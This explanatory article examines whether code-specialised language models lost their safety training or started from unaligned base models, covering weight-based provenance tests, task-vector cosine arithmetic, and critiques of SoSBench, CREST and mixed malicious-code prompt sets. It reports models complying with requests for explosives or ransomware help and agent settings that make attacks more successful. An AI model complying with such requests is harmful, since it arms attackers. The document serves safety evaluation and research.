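It also helps to run both models on one's own hardware, because a hosting provider's blocks can be mistaken for refusals by the model. In *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), five models labeled 6,675 prompts from collections of malicious-code requests. A hosting provider blocked 123 of the prompts sent to one of the models, citing its content policy.

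### Why "based on Llama 2" isn't enough

A developer who describes a model as "based on Llama 2" may have started from the Llama 2 base model, from Llama 2 Chat, or from someone else's model built on either one. For example, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) lists Llemma 7B, a mathematics model, as a fine-tune of Code Llama 7B, which descends from the Llama 2 base model. Similar wording can describe a model that shares only a network design with another, as DeepSeek-Coder does with DeepSeek LLM.

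On Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models, a model's "base model" tag is an unreliable guide to whether it was built from a chat model. The tag names whatever model the uploader started from, so a finished chat model can be listed as the "base". Uploaders fill in the tag themselves, and some leave it out or give only the name of the model family. Even a full name can mislead. Qwen3-32B, for example, is a chat model, but its name doesn't include "chat" or "instruct".

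The best evidence is a complete checkpoint name in a paper, model card or training file, such as the "deepseek-coder-33b-base" that WizardLM gives for WizardCoder 33B V1.1. If none is given, the next place to look is the weights.

### Finding the parent in the weights

Suppose a developer has published a code model and says only that it comes from Llama 2, which could mean the base model or the chat model. It is hard to tell which by comparing their weights with the code model's, because the base and chat models are almost identical. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares base models with their instruct versions. In all eight pairs, the cosine similarity between matching blocks was above 0.99. In Qwen2.5-7B, post-training changed all but 2 of the 339 weight arrays, but only slightly.

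Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching entries of a and b and adding up the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. A cosine of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means their directions are unrelated.

Subtracting the base model removes what the candidates have in common:

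d(chat) = chat − base

d(child) = child − base

The first difference is the chat vector that Huang and colleagues used for merging. Researchers call such differences *task vectors*, a term that *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) traces to 2022 work by Ilharco and colleagues.

If the code model came from the chat model, then child = chat + c, where c is the change made by code training. Subtracting the base gives d(child) = d(chat) + c, so the cosine between d(child) and d(chat) should be high as long as c is small. If the code model came from the base model, d(child) is just c, and we have no particular reason to expect it to resemble d(chat).

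Here is an invented example with three weights instead of billions. The base model is (5, −3, 8) and the chat model is (5.1, −3.2, 8.2), so d(chat) is (0.1, −0.2, 0.2), which has length 0.3. Light code training changes the weights by (0.1, 0.1, 0.05). Heavy code training changes them twenty times as much, by (2, 2, 1).

| Parent | Code training | d(child) | Cosine with d(chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
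| Base | Light | (0.1, 0.1, 0.05) | 0 |
| Chat | Light | (0.2, −0.1, 0.25) | 0.89 |
| Base | Heavy | (2, 2, 1) | 0 |
| Chat | Heavy | (2.1, 1.8, 1.2) | 0.10 |

For the lightly trained child of the chat model, the calculation is:

(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.25) ÷ (0.3 × 0.335) = 0.89

Without the subtraction, this child's weights have a cosine similarity above 0.999 with both candidates, and the base model scores slightly higher than the true parent.

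After heavy training the chat vector is still inside d(child), but c is now ten times as long and swamps it. When c is unrelated to d(chat), as it is here, the cosine depends only on r, the length of c divided by the length of d(chat):

cosine = 1 / √(1 + r²)

With r = 0.5 this gives 0.89, and with r = 10 it gives 0.10.

A cosine of 0.10 would still be far above chance in a real model, because two random directions in a model with 7 billion weights typically have a cosine of around 0.00001. But training doesn't move weights at random. Two developers who teach the same base model to follow instructions may push its weights in partly similar directions, and Code Llama - Instruct also learned from data made for Llama 2 Chat. Its d(child) could therefore have a small positive cosine with d(chat) even though none of its weights came from the chat model. Hundreds of billions of tokens of training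 may also undo parts of the chat vector rather than only adding to it.

A high cosine is good evidence of a chat parent, but a low one after heavy training is very weak evidence against one. Interpreting a value in between would require the cosines of similarly trained models known to come from the base model.

The test is sometimes easier because a developer who trains only part of a model leaves the other weights unchanged. Post-training usually changes nearly every array of weights, so if a large array in the code model matches the chat model exactly but differs from the base model, the code model almost certainly started from the chat model.

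The same arithmetic could also show how DeepSeek made V2.5, the model for which it "merged" its chat and code models. DeepSeek has published the weights of all three. If it took a simple weighted average, then:

V2.5 − code model = λ × (chat model − code model)

The two differences would point in the same direction, apart from rounding. A cosine near 1 would mean that V2.5 has a finished chat model as a direct parent. A much lower cosine would rule out a simple average with no further training, but it would not rule out every kind of merge.

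### How accurate the published tests are

Researchers have developed many tests of whether one model descends from another, mostly to catch companies that copy a model without credit. These tests are very accurate when the later training was light. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports that every weight-based method it compared separated related from unrelated models perfectly on clean benchmarks. Its own method gave versions of GPT-2 a score of 0.98 out of 1 after one pass of fine-tuning and at least 0.855 after losing 30% to 70% of their weights. *ZipLLM* (2025) shows why related models are fairly easy to identify. Three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B differed from their parent only slightly at each weight, while models from the Mistral family differed from it much more.

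These tests identify a model's family, but checking a claim about lost safety training requires knowing which member of the family was the parent, and most of the tests can't show that. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, ran three existing tests on base models and their instruct versions, and all the scores were between 0.997 and 1. A code model descended from either version would presumably score nearly the same against both. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) describes this insensitivity as a strength of its method. The method's fingerprint of Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct is "virtually identical" to that of the Llama base model, despite instruction tuning and safety training.

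Chen, Shang and Liu also developed a more sensitive measure of similarity between two models. It finds the strongest directions in each weight matrix and calculates how far they have rotated from one model to the other, counting the directions that moved most more heavily. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.823 against its instruct version, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.814. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B themselves on the Alpaca instructions, its similarity to the original fell steadily as they used more of the data, from 0.976 with a tenth of it to 0.889 with all of it.

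One could score a code model against both the base and the chat model and take the closer one as the more likely parent. That seems reasonable if the code model was only lightly trained, but Chen, Shang and Liu didn't test it on models whose parent was uncertain. Their fine-tuning experiments also used far less data than a typical code model is trained on.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports several tests on known descendants of Llama 2 7B, including Code Llama, which shows the effect of heavy training. Two of the tests, PCS and ICS, come from an earlier method called HuRef. The paper's own test, SeedPrint, gives the probability of seeing such a strong link between unrelated models, and a probability below 0.01 counts as a match.

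| Descendant of Llama 2 7B | Further training (tokens) | PCS | ICS | SeedPrint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (chat) | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.995 | 10⁻⁹⁶ |
| WizardMath (mathematics) | 1.8 billion | 1.000 | 0.999 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Meditron (medicine) | 48 billion | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.0005 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.686 | 0.337 | 0.002 |

PCS and ICS both failed to link Code Llama to its parent, but two other older tests succeeded, with scores of 0.948 and 0.995. *Independence Tests for Language Models* found that, by one measure, Code Llama 7B is further from Llama 2 7B than two models trained from scratch in other runs. The paper's own tests still detected the relationship.

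Whether a test can identify a model's parent depends on the type of text used in further training as well as the amount. Li, Tong and colleagues further trained a small web-text model on either children's stories or GitHub code. Three of the four older tests still identified the parent after training on stories, but all four failed after training on code. One gave the true descendant a lower similarity score (0.557) than a model from a different starting point (0.580). The researchers conclude that the older tests largely measure how similar two models' training text is. If so, code models are among the hardest models for these tests to trace.

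SeedPrint got both cases right because it checks for traces of a network's random starting weights. These weights make some of the network's internal units respond unusually strongly to random input, and traces of this pattern survive training. But a base model and its chat version began with the same random weights, so SeedPrint can't be expected to tell which of them was the code model's parent.

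If a company keeps a model's weights secret, as Cursor does with Composer 2, outsiders can examine only its outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes checking whether a model's outputs are statistically closer to those of a suspected parent than to those of unrelated models. It defines the task as recognizing "lighter customization such as fine-tuning", which doesn't cover continued pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning.

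No published test can reliably determine whether a code model was built from a base model or a chat model once it has been trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of code. A claim that such a model lost its safety training therefore depends on the developer's account of how it was trained.

### SoSBench: two explanations and no parent

*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,000 requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making explosives, across six scientific fields, and measured how often each model's answers broke a safety policy. Six of the models were specialized for fields such as medicine and chemistry, and they broke the policy in 59.3% to 91.5% of their answers.

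Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. A model may lose safety it already had when it is trained further on specialist text, and they give BioMistral, a biomedical model, as an example. Or a model may never have been fully safe, because its developer started from a base model and added too little safety training, as with Med-LLaMA. Jiang and colleagues "posit" these explanations but don't test them, because they don't give scores for the specialists' parent models.

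BioMistral broke the policy on 91.5% of these requests, the highest rate of any model tested. Without the same measurement for its parent models, we can't tell how much of that rate is due to specialist training. If its parent had already broken the policy 85% of the time, specialist training would explain only a small part of it. The tested version, BioMistral-7B-SLERP, has more than one parent to measure because SLERP is a method for merging the weights of two models.

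Whether the specialists did worse than general models depends on which general models are compared. DeepSeek-R1 broke the policy 84.9% of the time and Grok-3 84.0%, both higher rates than five of the six specialists, while Claude and GPT-5 broke it far less often. SoSBench helps distinguish the two explanations, but none of its specialists is a code model, so it can't show which explanation applies to any code model.

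### CREST: insecure code is not a missing refusal

*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) claims more directly that fine-tuning on code causes "the most severe safety degradation" of the three specialties tested. The paper presents CREST, a method for making specialist models safer while they run.

The code model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, whose parent was not an aligned model. Gan and colleagues didn't test that parent. The "Base" column in their results contains the specialist models' scores without CREST. The claim that the code model lost its safety training comes from their definition of a specialist as a general model whose fine-tuning has degraded its safety, which can't show that this happened to a particular model.

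The evidence cited for this claim is a score of 0.18 on 351 items from CyberSecEval. The score is the share of answers that contained insecure code, such as a database query that an attacker could hijack, so lower is better. It doesn't measure whether the model would write ransomware on request. A model that never refuses can score well by writing secure code, and refusing all 351 requests would give a perfect score of 0.

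Gan and colleagues then rank this figure against two others that measure different things:

| Specialty | Model | What the score measures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Insecure code, lower is better | 0.18 |
| Mathematics | Mathstral-7B | Safe responses to sensitive questions | 0.92 |
| Medicine | MedGemma-1.5-4B | Refusals of unsafe medical questions | 0.99 |

Writing insecure code 18% of the time doesn't show a greater loss of safety than giving unsafe responses 8% of the time, because the two rates have different scales and starting points. The models also come from three different companies. On MoCHA's requests for malicious code, the same Qwen model refused slightly more often than GPT-4o.

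CREST reduced the insecure-code rate from 0.18 to 0.14, or from about 63 answers to about 49. This result holds wherever the insecure code came from. Testing the claim about degradation would require scores for Qwen2.5-7B on the same 351 items, and a claim about refusals would require a different test.

### Refusal rates from different prompt sets

When nobody has tested the parent and child together, it is tempting to take the parent's refusal rate from one paper and the child's from another. MoCHA's results show how badly this can go wrong. The smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model refused all 36 coding requests from AdvBench and 8.3% of the MoCHA requests. If the first figure belonged to a parent and the second to its child, the safety erosion would be:

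E = 100 − 8.3 = 91.7 points

But both figures are for the same model.

Young and Moody's review of thirteen prompt sets explains why this happens. Some sets ask openly for malware, and others disguise the request, spread it over a conversation or give an agent a half-written malicious project to finish. The requests in Innoc2Scam-bench look innocent, and the test is whether the model's code contains a link to a scam website, so a model can do badly without having missed any malicious request. Results also depend on how the model is run. The paper on another set, JAWS-Bench, reports that running a model inside a coding agent makes attacks about 1.6 times as successful as sending it the prompt alone.

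Sets also differ in how many of their prompts ask for code at all. Because code models refuse harmful explanations more often than matching requests for code, by 4.5 to 71.8 points in Young and Moody's unpublished benchmark, a model's overall refusal rate depends on the mix. If w is the share of prompts that ask for code, then:

R = w × R(code) + (1 − w) × R(text)

*Code as a Weapon* found that more than 99% of the prompts in RMCBench are requests for code. In an earlier count by the same team, 129 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench were, or about 25%. Moving from RMCBench to AdvBench would therefore raise a model's refusal rate by about three quarters of the gap between its refusal rates on text and code requests. That is about 3 percentage points for the model with the smallest gap and about 54 for the one with the largest. This estimate is rough because AdvBench also covers subjects such as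 fraud and weapons, but it shows that the mix of text and code requests alone could produce a large apparent loss of safety.

*Code as a Weapon* used five models to sort prompts from eight collections into 4,748 requests for code and 1,923 requests for harmful knowledge. An earlier panel of five different models had given the same label to 94% of the prompts that both panels sorted, so the distinction doesn't seem to depend on which models do the sorting. Someone testing a parent and child model could give both only the code requests. The tester would still need a reliable way to decide which answers are refusals, because the labels apply only to the prompts.

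### Whether the cause matters if the risk is the same

A model that writes ransomware on request is equally dangerous today whether it lost its refusals or never had any. Filters that block malicious requests before they reach the model help equally in both cases. A company choosing between two finished models should compare how they behave and can ignore which models they were built from.

The cause matters to anyone who wants to fix the model or build the next one. Two code models might each refuse 20% of malware requests, even though one came from a chat model that refused 80% and the other from a base model that refused 5%. The first model lost 60 percentage points during code training, so that stage needs to change. Mixing safety examples into the code data is a good first step, since it worked for Alssum and colleagues. The developer could also blend the finished model with the aligned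 chat model it came from, as Farn and colleagues did.

The second developer gained 15 points and has no lost safety training to recover. Protecting the base model's few refusals during code training would save 5 points at most. This developer needs to train on more safety data, such as the MoCHA examples, after the code stage or merge the model with an aligned sibling.

Some repair methods work only on models fine-tuned from an aligned model. Gan and colleagues describe an earlier method, SafetyLock, that restores a fine-tuned model's safety using the internal activity of the aligned model it came from. A model like Qwen2.5-Coder has no such ancestor. CREST doesn't require one because it borrows from any aligned chat model, even one from another company.

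A wrong diagnosis can also mislead other developers. A developer who believes that code training erased Code Llama's safety training might start from a base model instead, reasoning that it has no safety training to lose, and add no safety data. The resulting model would have no safety training.
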